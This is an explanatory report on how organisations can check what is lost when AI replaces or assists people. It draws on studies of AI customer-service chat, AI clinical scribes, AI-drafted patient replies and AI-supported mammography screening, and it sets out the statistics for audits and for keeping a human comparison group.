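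One sample chat can't show how often this happens. The low ratings could reflect an abrupt tone, missing help, or a dislike of dealing with software. The researchers scored supervisors' messages for empathy and useful questions, but didn't score the AI's. Scoring the AI's messages and the control group's with the same rubric would be a good first test. Alibaba could also change the AI's wording at random while keeping the solutions the same. If ratings recovered, the wording was the cause, and if they didn't, reviewers should look for help that people gave and the AI left out.

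Making AI chattier may not improve customers' ratings. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that used scripted dialogues to test small talk by AI shop assistants. In the first, with 386 participants, small talk lowered satisfaction by 0.62 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect. In the second and third, people didn't expect small talk from AI and thought it made the conversation awkward.

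In the fourth experiment, people preferred small talk that related to the purchase. An assistant in an online coffee-machine shop might ask about the customer's taste in coffee instead of mentioning the flu season. This experiment compared relevant small talk only with irrelevant small talk, so it doesn't show that either is better than none. The reported comparisons also don't include a human assistant, who might have seemed just as awkward. Still, the results suggest that a company can't restore care by adding friendly remarks. The question about coffee is useful because the answer can change what the assistant recommends.

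### When AI assists a human agent

AI can also suggest replies to a human agent instead of talking to the customer. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied this with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* reports that agents with AI suggestions replied 22% faster and that their messages contained more empathy, information and solutions, with the largest gain in empathy. The experiment's data run from December 2020 to November 2021, according to the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, so the system predates ChatGPT.

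The benefit depended on why the customer made contact. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription ended the chat in a noticeably better mood, because AI helped agents find out why and suggest alternatives. The mood of customers with repeat complaints barely improved. Many had recurring delivery problems, which better messages could not fix.

The effect of reply speed also depended on what had happened before the chat. When a chatbot had already failed to understand a customer, a very fast reply from the human agent made the customer suspect another bot, while a slower reply improved the customer's mood. A company that looked only at average response time would count the slower reply as worse service.

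Results can vary by worker as well as by type of case. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested an AI assistant with 5,940 fairly new Alibaba agents in January and February 2024. Access raised ratings by 0.042 points on average and had no significant effect on repeat contacts. Dividing agents into fifths by their earlier ratings, the researchers estimate that ratings rose by 0.812 points in the bottom fifth and fell by 0.283 in the top fifth, whose customers also made slightly more repeat contacts.

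The size of these effects is doubtful. Ratings depend partly on luck, so agents with the worst ratings one month tend to improve the next, and those with the best tend to slip, even if nothing changes. Comparing agents who had the assistant with control agents in the same fifth should remove this effect, making the estimate for the bottom fifth smaller than the raw improvement. But the estimate is almost identical to the raw improvement, a rise of 0.797 in the bottom fifth's average among agents with the assistant. An evaluator should ask how the control agents in each fifth changed.

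The evidence of harm to the top fifth is stronger because it doesn't depend only on ratings. When these agents used the assistant, they took 9% longer in total to answer customers, and more customers came back within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant led these agents to switch between chats more often. If so, a company could improve its average results by giving the assistant to weaker agents and letting the best ones work without it.

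### A vendor's evidence that AI matches human staff

Newer AI agents may have closed some of the gap seen in 2024. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, an AI sales agent, on 100 websites from May to September 2026. Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that makes Javo. On 20 of the sites, the trial randomly offered each visitor one of several options, including Javo and the site's usual human chat staff. Javo told visitors that it was an AI.

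Of the visitors who started a chat with Javo, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a promising sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who started one with a person. Average satisfaction was 4.42 out of five with Javo and 4.43 with a person. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

The paper gives two different non-inferiority margins for sales. The methods section allows Javo to do up to 10% worse than people in relative terms, while the abstract and results use 7%. The estimated difference was 0.5% in Javo's favour, with a 95% interval from −5.0% to 6.0%, so Javo passes with either margin. The reported p-value of 0.004 matches the stricter 7%. The change therefore did not help Javo, but the paper's list of deviations from its plan doesn't mention it. An appendix refers to a "registered plan", although the paper elsewhere claims no study registration or independent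 statistical review.

The larger problem is that the main comparison includes only people who started a chat. The trial assigned visitors at random, but visitors chose whether to send a message, and a window with a person's first name may attract different people from one that announces an AI. Tannenbaum recognises this and promises two checks: a comparison of all visitors, and limits on how much the difference in who chatted could affect the result. The results include neither check for the human comparison.

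Satisfaction scores came from about 9,600 of the roughly 93,000 people who chatted, a lower response rate than Taobao's. The trial also tracked returns, cancellations and complaints, which could reveal bad advice, but for these measures it compared Javo with having no agent, not with human staff. The results therefore can't show whether a human seller would have talked some customers out of an unsuitable sofa.

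The trial does offer some evidence about attentiveness. Javo asked about the customer's needs before its first recommendation in 82% of conversations, and human staff did so in 81%. Javo dealt successfully with an objection in 60% of conversations, compared with 57% for human staff. These figures make it less likely that Javo matched human sales only by pushing harder. They also suggest that low ratings like those at Alibaba aren't inevitable, though selling differs from handling problems after a sale.

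The paper doesn't break down its comparison with humans by type of customer or site. If one visitor in ten were 20% less likely to buy from Javo and the rest were 2.8% more likely, the average would still be about 0.5% in Javo's favour. Other field trials don't provide this breakdown either. Tannenbaum cites a 2025 experiment in which an AI chatbot raised sales by 16.3% on a large retail platform, but that experiment compared the chatbot with no service at all.

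### Which breakdowns to request

An evaluator should ask the vendor or the company's own analysts for these results:

- **By issue and first message.** These are fixed before AI replies, so the comparison stays randomised. The first message can also identify customers who are already upset.
- **By earlier contact.** New enquiries, repeat complaints and customers whom a bot has already failed need separate results.
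- **By who finished the chat.** For transfers, the results should show the reason, how late the transfer came, and what the worker did next. For chats that AI finished alone, reviewers should read a random sample.
- **By worker.** This shows whether AI matches the best staff or only the average, and whether an AI assistant makes anyone worse.
- **By response to the survey.** Each group needs its own response rate and a follow-up sample of customers who didn't answer.

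Every result should come with the number of cases and a confidence interval. With ratings as varied as Taobao's, a company needs roughly 310 rated chats per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.4 points. If 17% of customers respond, that means about 1,800 chats with AI and 1,800 with people for each type of case. For rarer types of case, reading the transcripts will reveal more than an average rating.

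Testing many types of case also produces false alarms. If AI and people are equally good at 20 types, an analyst using the usual 5% threshold should expect about one significant difference by chance. It is better to choose a few types in advance from the register of functions, starting with the ones where a missed problem would do the most harm, and to confirm any surprising result with new data.

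A company can use AI to score thousands of transcripts, but it should check the scores against human judgment for each quality separately. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) tested a system that assesses customers' problems and directs them to the right help. Automated scores agreed with human scores 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration. In the Alibaba study, agreement on empathy was about 95%. That study's scoring instructions included worked examples and a rule that a standard apology does not count as high empathy, and the human reviewers used the same definitions.

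## Checking AI work that a person signs: clinical notes and patient messages

In medicine, AI often drafts documents that a clinician then corrects and signs. Having someone who knows the patient read every draft should protect against silent loss, but only if that person notices what the draft leaves out.

An *AI scribe* is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The clinician starts the recording, speech recognition turns it into a transcript, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note covering what the patient reported, what the examination found, the diagnosis and the plan. The clinician then edits the draft and signs it. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) tested six scribes on recordings of simulated visits. Five produced a note about a minute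 after a 15-minute visit ended.

An AI scribe can lose information when the speech recognition mishears a word or the language model leaves out an important remark. Other information never reaches the recording. The Hospitalist reports that Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, told an interviewer that scribes can document only what someone says aloud. If a doctor sees a rash but doesn't mention it, it will be missing from the draft. *Beyond human ears* adds that a human scribe in the room might notice a patient's visible distress, which audio-only software cannot do.

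### Why omissions are hard to find

In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, one AI draft told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which nobody had suggested. Another left out that a patient had been tired and losing weight. The doctors who found these errors gave both the second-highest severity rating. A doctor can see that something is wrong with the aspirin instruction just by reading it. The omission is harder to catch because nothing on the page prompts her to think of it, so she has to remember the remark or go back to the recording. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider health care, likewise explains that finding an omission means recognising what is absent.

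The experimental evidence for this difference is stronger for software than for people. Because human review is expensive, some companies use an AI "judge", a second model that compares the note with the transcript and flags problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such judges on 500 pairs of notes they had built, each with a correct note and a copy in which one fact had been removed, added or changed. The eight judge designs scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or changed, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%. When the judges saw a single note without its pair, none of the eight reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than correct ones.

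Doctors may not find omissions harder to catch than false statements. Fox and colleagues cite a simulation in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught both about equally often, but only a quarter to a third of the time. The simulation included just four flawed drafts, so it is still reasonable to expect people to find omissions harder. But reviewers can't be relied on to catch false statements either.

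### The UC Davis pilot

UC Davis Health tried an AI scribe in its clinics in July and August 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 31 volunteer doctors used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They looked for four kinds of error:

- An omission is something the doctor would have included if writing the note without AI.
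- Invented content is false information that nobody discussed.
- An accidental inclusion is real information from the visit that the draft wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person, such as a spouse's medicine listed as the patient's.
- Bias is wording or selection that could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group.

The doctors also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

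| | Omission | Invented content | Accidental inclusion | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with the error | 64 (18.0%) | 41 (11.5%) | 33 (9.3%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| Severity 1 to 3 | 57 | 32 | 28 | 2 |
| Severity 4 or 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error, but invented content was more often serious. Nineteen of the rated drafts (5.3%) had at least one error of severity 4 or 5. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had such an error before anyone corrected them.

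These figures include only what the doctors noticed. The doctors rated drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, so one who had forgotten the remark about weight loss would have reported no omission. If the doctors noticed omissions in only a third of the drafts that had them, the true share would be about 54% rather than 18%. The pilot had no independent check to show how many they missed.

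The scribe's supplier could also measure how much the doctors edited the drafts of 960 notes. They changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. One doctor changed 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%. The doctors may have read the unedited notes and found nothing to change, since they had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. But Taylor and colleagues don't report how many of the unedited notes contained errors, so we can't tell from the 14.9% how carefully the doctors read them.

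### How a serious omission can still score 3 out of 4

Taylor and colleagues combined the ratings into a single quality score from 0 to 4. It is the sum of four components, each worth 1 − (0.2 × severity).

One draft left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed with the patient, an omission rated 5 for severity. The omission component scores 1 − (0.2 × 5), or 0. If the draft has no other errors, the other three components score 1 each, and the total is 3 out of 4. A draft with three milder errors, rated 2, 2 and 1 and each in a different component, gets the same total.

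Only 3.1% of drafts scored below 3, but this figure excludes drafts with a single error of the worst severity, which score exactly 3. The mean score, which the severity ratings imply is about 3.82, also barely reflects severe omissions. Three drafts had an omission of severity 5, and if the scribe had avoided all three, the mean would have risen by less than 0.01.

The score is still useful for comparing the general quality of drafts, and Taylor and colleagues also publish the severity ratings, so readers can find the serious errors. A hospital that adopted only the score would miss them.

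### Newer scribes, and who counts the errors

Scribes have changed since 2024. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. One AI model searched for possible errors, and a panel of models rejected every finding it could reasonably dispute. Even so, 31.3% of the notes had at least one confirmed error. The scribes had no access to patient records, and the figure fell to 24.8% when invented names and dates were excluded. Two clinicians independently checked different samples of the confirmed errors. One upheld 20 of 21, and the other upheld all 12.

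Some of the omissions would be easy to miss. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note contained the right advice for gastroenteritis but no diagnosis. In another, the note recorded a prescription but left out the patient's answer to a question about allergies.

The researchers then changed only the reviewer's instructions. Given the same possible errors from a sample of 115 notes, the model flagged 27.8% of the notes when told to reject any finding it could dispute, and 96.5% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The two instructions set different standards for a good note, so neither figure is the true error rate. A hospital comparing two scribes therefore needs to have the same reviewers check both with the same instructions.

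This also makes it hard to tell how much scribes have improved. The 2026 census found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at UC Davis two years earlier, but it covered different consultations and applied a different standard.

### Comparisons with notes that people wrote

Doctors leave things out too, so the error rate of AI notes alone can't show whether a hospital would lose anything by using them. In 2024, Gold Coast Hospital in Australia ran an AI scribe in the background in five outpatient clinics while doctors wrote their notes as usual. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared 18 pairs of notes from the same visits. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, and the doctors' notes 34.6. The AI notes were better organised and more thorough (4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness, against 3.94) but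 slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83).

The accuracy gap totals three points across all 18 pairs, so one or two notes could account for it. A single clinician on the project team did the scoring. But the comparison has an important strength: the human notes came from ordinary clinics. One doctor in the trial recalled writing "very minimalist" letters for a disability scheme because they took so much time. If the scribe's letters leave something out, the doctor's old letters may have left out more.

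Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger comparison, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*. Doctors and an October 2024 AI scribe made by Suki, the company behind the study, each wrote notes from recordings of 97 visits. Specialists who didn't know which notes were AI-written rated the AI notes as more thorough than the doctors' but less accurate and less concise. They found invented content in 31% of their reviews of AI notes and 20% of their reviews of doctors' notes. Overall, they preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the doctor's note 39% of the time. The doctors had not attended the visits, so they couldn't add anything they had seen in the room.

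UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a US Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary-care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, and thoroughness was one of AI's weakest points. The gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

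The recordings may explain part of the difference. NEJM Clinician notes that speakers had accents in two of the five visits, one visit had background noise, and both people wore face masks in one. These conditions are common in real clinics, so they don't invalidate the result. Clinicians writing for a study may also take more care than doctors at the end of a busy clinic. A hospital should therefore test a scribe on its own recordings, including the difficult ones, and compare the scribe's notes with those its staff normally write.

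Some emergency doctors already had human scribes to write their notes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) describes a pilot with 426 AI-scribed and 284 human-scribed visits. Note quality was similar for adults but lower with AI for children. This may be because parents often speak for their children, and Ha and colleagues found that extra speakers could make scribes less accurate. For adult patients, doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section of the record with the AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. A hospital that replaced human scribes might save on wages but shift some of the scribes' work to its doctors.

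There is less evidence from psychology. Engan, Landstad and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, surveyed 13 psychologists and 18 physicians in Norway who had used an AI scribe for about a month in early 2025. The clinicians rated an AI note lowest on thoroughness, at 3.9 out of 5. A few said notes were incomplete or lacked biopsychosocial detail, meaning how a patient's body, mind and circumstances affect one another. That detail may be the most important part of the note for a psychologist. The study had no human-written notes for comparison.

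Yet 71% of the same clinicians agreed that the scribe made them more attentive during consultations. At Gold Coast, 68% of the 22 patients who returned a survey said their clinician had spent more time speaking directly to them. Both results are impressions from small groups, but they suggest a benefit that reviewing the notes could not detect. A hospital needs to measure the quality of both the notes and the conversation, because a scribe could improve the conversation while making the notes worse.

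### Whether writing the note helped the doctor think

Writing a note may help the writer as well as the reader. A junior doctor who has to put a diagnosis into words may realise that she forgot to ask about family history. If AI drafts the note for her, she may sign it without noticing the omission.

Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman (2026), in *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, take this risk seriously, especially for trainees. They say that writing notes helps people organise their thoughts and find gaps in their knowledge. But they found no published studies of how AI scribes affect medical students who are just learning to reason and write notes. The Turkish tutoring trial shows that learners can come to depend on AI that does the work for them, though it studied school maths, which is very different from diagnosis. Experienced doctors may do most of their thinking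 during the visit, in which case typing up the note afterwards adds little.

Shafazand and colleagues suggest that trainees write their own assessment and plan before they see the AI draft. A teaching hospital could test this by randomly choosing which visits follow that order, then comparing how many diagnoses the trainees considered and how often a supervisor had to add a missing test. If the order made no difference, the hospital could stop asking for the extra writing. It should also check whether anyone else uses that writing, as CONCERN uses nurses' comments.

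### Warm replies that don't ask enough

Many hospitals let patients message their doctors online, and some now use AI to draft the replies. The drafts often score well on empathy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which 49 health professionals judged replies by GPT-3.5 to be more empathetic and readable than doctors' replies, with no significant difference in accuracy. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that several other studies also found AI replies more empathetic.

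Those 49 raters were not patients, who might have judged the replies differently. Still, the result agrees with experiments by Wenger and colleagues, in which people imagining their own distress also rated AI replies higher. AI can write a sympathetic message, and it is easy to improve on a doctor's hurried "Results fine, no action needed."

A sympathetic message may still overlook what the patient needs. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* assessed AI replies to 139 general messages for several communication skills. Building rapport was a strength in 51% of replies and a weakness in 19%. Gathering information, which includes asking suitable follow-up questions, was a strength in 30% and a weakness in 37%. Alibaba's supervisors likewise kept a kind tone with frustrated customers but asked fewer useful questions.

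The problem still appears in a 2026 Dartmouth study, which used 146,000 real conversations to compare AI drafts with the replies doctors would write. The drafts often ran too long and skipped follow-up questions, according to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) adds that they often missed the clinical context.

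*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* gives an example from a Dutch hospital of what a clinician can add. A patient who had had norovirus was due to send in a stool sample. The AI draft explained that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting that long. The clinician's reply began with sympathy, then identified the test the patient was due to have, recommended waiting four weeks, and explained what would happen if the result was high. A patient who received the AI draft wouldn't have known the next step, even though the draft wasn't obviously wrong.

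Clinicians at that hospital often kept little of the AI's text. They started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but they used more than a tenth of its text in fewer than half of those replies. This protects patients from poor drafts but reduces the time saved.

### Errors that doctors let through

In the 2025 simulation mentioned earlier, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI drafts. Twenty primary-care doctors each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

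Each error was missed by 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors, epocrates reports, and doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Medical Economics adds that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

If 35% to 45% of the doctors left a single flawed draft unedited, that is seven to nine doctors. If 13 to 15 missed the error, at least four edited the draft without fixing the error. They may have improved the greeting or shortened a paragraph, so an edited draft isn't proof that someone checked the facts.

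The doctors worked in a simulation, where mistakes could not hurt anyone, so they may be more careful with real patients. But real clinics are busier and errors may be rarer there, which may make doctors less careful. A Gold Coast doctor expected checking to decline as people got used to the scribe, saying "busy doctors don't check things". Another said that checking a doubtful draft could take as long as writing the note.

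Even a low error rate matters if people miss most errors. In an earlier study at Mass General Brigham, reviewers judged 7% of AI replies unsafe to send unedited. If doctors missed those as often as they missed the errors in the simulation, about five unsafe replies would reach patients for every hundred the AI drafted. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies used different drafts.

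Human review can work much better than this. *For the record* cites evidence that review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A hospital can't assume that its own reviewers do as well without testing them.

### How to check the checking

A check can start with a random sample of visits that patients have agreed to record. Before opening the draft, a reviewer listens to the recording and lists the essentials: why the patient came, the diagnosis, medicines and allergies, any warning signs, what worried the patient, and what should happen next. The clinician who saw the patient adds anything important that nobody said aloud. The reviewer then looks for each item in the draft, because it is easier to check whether a note mentions the patient's weight loss than to check whether anything is missing.

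This method clearly helped the AI judges that had struggled with omissions. Fox and colleagues had a judge list the facts in the transcript and check each one against the note. One version flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. Another flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of correct notes. Even that version missed most of the notes with omissions, so an AI judge can't replace the human reviewer. Fox and colleagues tested the method on AI judges, so a hospital should also check that it helps human reviewers.

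The hospital can measure how many omissions reviewers miss by planting some. It removes one important fact from each of several accurate notes and mixes these with untouched notes in a practice system, where they can't enter a real patient's record. Someone should confirm that each fact is gone. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

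If reviewers catch 6 of 20 planted omissions, the catch rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 52%. If they catch 30 of 100, the interval narrows to about 22% to 40%. The untouched notes show how often reviewers report a problem that isn't there. If these false alarms are rare, the true share of real notes with an omission is roughly the share in which reviewers report one, divided by the catch rate. This assumes that real omissions are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

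The hospital should also track how many notes each clinician signs unedited and compare that with the sample. Suppose the reviewers find that 30% of drafts need a correction, but one doctor signs 90% of hers unedited. If only 70% of her drafts were correct, at least 20% needed a correction that she didn't make. This assumes that her drafts are about as good as everyone else's, so someone should read a few of her notes before raising it with her.

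The measure must count completely unedited notes. According to the abstract of the Gold Coast study, clinicians accepted 58% of the scribe's output without modification. But that figure is an average score for how many words the draft and final note share, so it can't be used to work out how many notes were left unedited.

Finally, the hospital should report the worst error in each note separately from the average score. For UC Davis, the report would show a mean score of 3.82 out of 4 and that 19 of 356 drafts (5.3%, 95% interval 3.4% to 8.2%) had an error of severity 4 or 5. The hospital should make the same count for signed notes to see how many serious errors the clinicians corrected. It should also briefly describe each serious error that remains after signing, such as "CT scan discussed but not recorded", so that someone can correct the record and contact the patient if necessary.

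## Watching for losses after the switch

A trial before the switch lasts weeks or months and tests only the functions someone listed. Once AI is doing the job, its supplier updates the model, staff adapt to it, and customers bring problems the trial never included. The organisation has to keep checking, with several methods, because each one misses something.

| Method | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
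|---|---|---|
| Retained human group: a random share of cases that people still handle | Differences between AI and people in anything the organisation measures | Anything nobody measures, and changes that affect both groups |
| Delayed outcomes | Missed problems that come to light later | Losses that leave no record, and faults in the newest version |
| Random in-depth audits | Fairly common faults, including ones the customer didn't notice | Rare faults, and whatever the record leaves out |
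| Complaints | Visible mistakes and new kinds of problem | Help that customers didn't know they should have had |
| Interviews with people who left without complaining | Reasons for leaving that no survey asks about | How common each reason is |
| Measures that earn nobody a reward | Gains on a target that came at the expense of something else | Functions unrelated to the chosen measures |

### Why detection rates can't show what a reading missed

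Breast screening is a good example of researchers planning in advance to measure a delayed outcome. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to call her back for more tests. If the tests find cancer, it counts as detected. If the radiologists see nothing suspicious, she doesn't get the tests, which might have found a cancer they missed.

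The detection rate therefore counts only the cancers that readers found. Two clinics could each find five cancers per 1,000 women while one missed a single cancer and the other missed four. AI could even raise the detection rate while missing more of the dangerous cancers, if it found enough extra slow-growing ones.

An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled round. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologist Kristina Lång says these cancers are typically more aggressive and calls their frequency a central measure of how well screening works.

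An interval cancer doesn't prove that someone made a mistake, because the tumour may have appeared or grown after the screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists sorted the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers into those with no sign of cancer, those with minimal signs, and those where the readers had missed the cancer. If women are randomly assigned to two ways of reading, new tumours should be about equally common in both groups, so a clear difference in interval cancers would suggest that the reading caused it.

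### How AI did in the MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which Lång led, randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the trial's design in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the images without the marks.

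AI mostly replaced the second reader. A radiologist still read every examination, so the trial doesn't show what would happen without any.

The researchers chose the interval cancer rate as their main outcome and set a non-inferiority margin of 20%. Because interval cancers are rare, they calculated that they needed 100,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the result after two years of follow-up. The table combines it with the earlier figures.

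| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back who didn't have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of known cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers than screening without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set, so AI passed their test. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

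The delayed outcome also helps to interpret the extra detections. AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the groups were similar at the start, many of the extra cancers would probably have stayed unnoticed for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives or lead to unnecessary treatment for some women. The extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones, and AI did not find more of the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers, which is reassuring. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

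These early detections also affect the last row of the table, where the 80.5% is 338 divided by all 420 known cancers in the AI group. A cancer that would have stayed hidden for ten years raises that share just as much as one that would have caused symptoms within months, so the interval cancer rate is better evidence of what the readers missed.

Invasive lobular cancer shows why the follow-up was necessary. Screening found 31 of these cancers with AI and 40 without it. The difference may be due to chance, but these cancers can be hard to see and are more likely to become interval cancers. If the loss was real, the overall rise in detection would have hidden it. The follow-up gave no sign of a wider problem with dangerous cancers. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48) or of a more aggressive subtype (43 against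 59).

### When the answer arrives after an update

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. It enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, by which time suppliers had newer products. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial mammography model on past examinations. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share was 44.5% with the new version and 45.0% with the old one. A supplier could truthfully advertise the improvement on detected cancers even though the model had become no better at flagging missed ones.

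As the comparison also shows, once an organisation knows how its past cases ended, it can run each new version of the AI on them and count how many of the previously missed problems it flags. This takes days instead of years. The test can't show how staff would respond to the new version, so the organisation still has to follow current cases.

Faster measures can check safety in the meantime. After about 80,000 women had taken part in MASAI, the researchers compared detection rates, which were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. That was enough to show that detection had not fallen sharply. Lång was the only participating radiologist who learned this result before enrolment ended, so it could not influence how the others read mammograms.

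Other organisations can find delayed outcomes to track by asking what would eventually happen if a function in the register disappeared. A bank could count customers who lose money to fraud within three months of a call, and a school could look at attendance the following year. Either would need to record from the first day which cases AI handled and which version was used, so that someone can later connect the outcomes to the service.

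### How many cases it takes

Few organisations have 100,000 cases to study. Suppose auditors read 300 randomly chosen cases and find no serious omissions. If the true rate of serious omissions is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The auditors can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. For any audit that finds no serious omissions, this upper limit is about three divided by the number of cases read.

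This assumes that auditors notice every omission. If they notice only a third, as in the better results from the simulation with AI-drafted patient messages, the limit rises to about 3%.

Detecting a change takes many more cases. The approximate number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.5% takes about 7,700 cases per group, or 15,400 in all. At those rates, the groups would have about 77 and 116 serious omissions.

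| | Small clinic | School | Large call centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 5,000 visits | 600 pupils | 2 million calls |
| Cases affected each year at a rate of 1% | 50 | 6 | 20,000 |
| Time to collect 15,400 cases | 3 years | 26 years | 3 days |

The clinic would see 300 patients in about three weeks, so an occasional audit is practical. With roughly 300 visits in each group, it could detect a rise in serious omissions from 1% to 5%, which would be a severe decline in quality. To detect smaller changes, it should pool its results with other clinics that use the same system in the same way. It should also investigate every serious omission, because more patients would be harmed while it waited for a statistically significant number.

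The school has too few pupils to test for rare failures, so it should measure a more common outcome. With 300 pupils in each group, it could detect a rise in persistent absence from 10% to 18%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would require about 3,800 pupils per group, and more in practice, because classmates share teachers and influence one another. But if 60 pupils are often absent, someone at the school can talk to all of them.

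The call centre doesn't have enough people to audit 15,400 calls, which at ten minutes each would take over 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. It can look for small changes using outcomes its computers already record, such as repeat contacts, and save human auditors for a few hundred cases that need careful reading. It will need separate numbers for each important type of case.

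### Keeping some cases with people

After the switch, a *retained human group* lets the organisation keep making the kind of comparison MASAI made. Without one, it can only compare results from before and after the switch, so a price rise or a bad flu season could look like an effect of AI.

The software should assign cases at random before anyone knows how difficult they are, and analysts should count each case in its original group whatever happens later. MASAI counted 342 women in the AI group even though a software failure prevented AI from analysing their images. If a call centre instead moved AI's hardest calls into the human group's results, the people would look worse and the AI better.

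The people in the retained group may also lose skill. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, in which doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. This is weak evidence of lost skill, since other things may have changed too. But if people lose skill, an AI system could keep outperforming them while the service gets worse. The evaluator should therefore also compare the retained group with its own results from before the switch.

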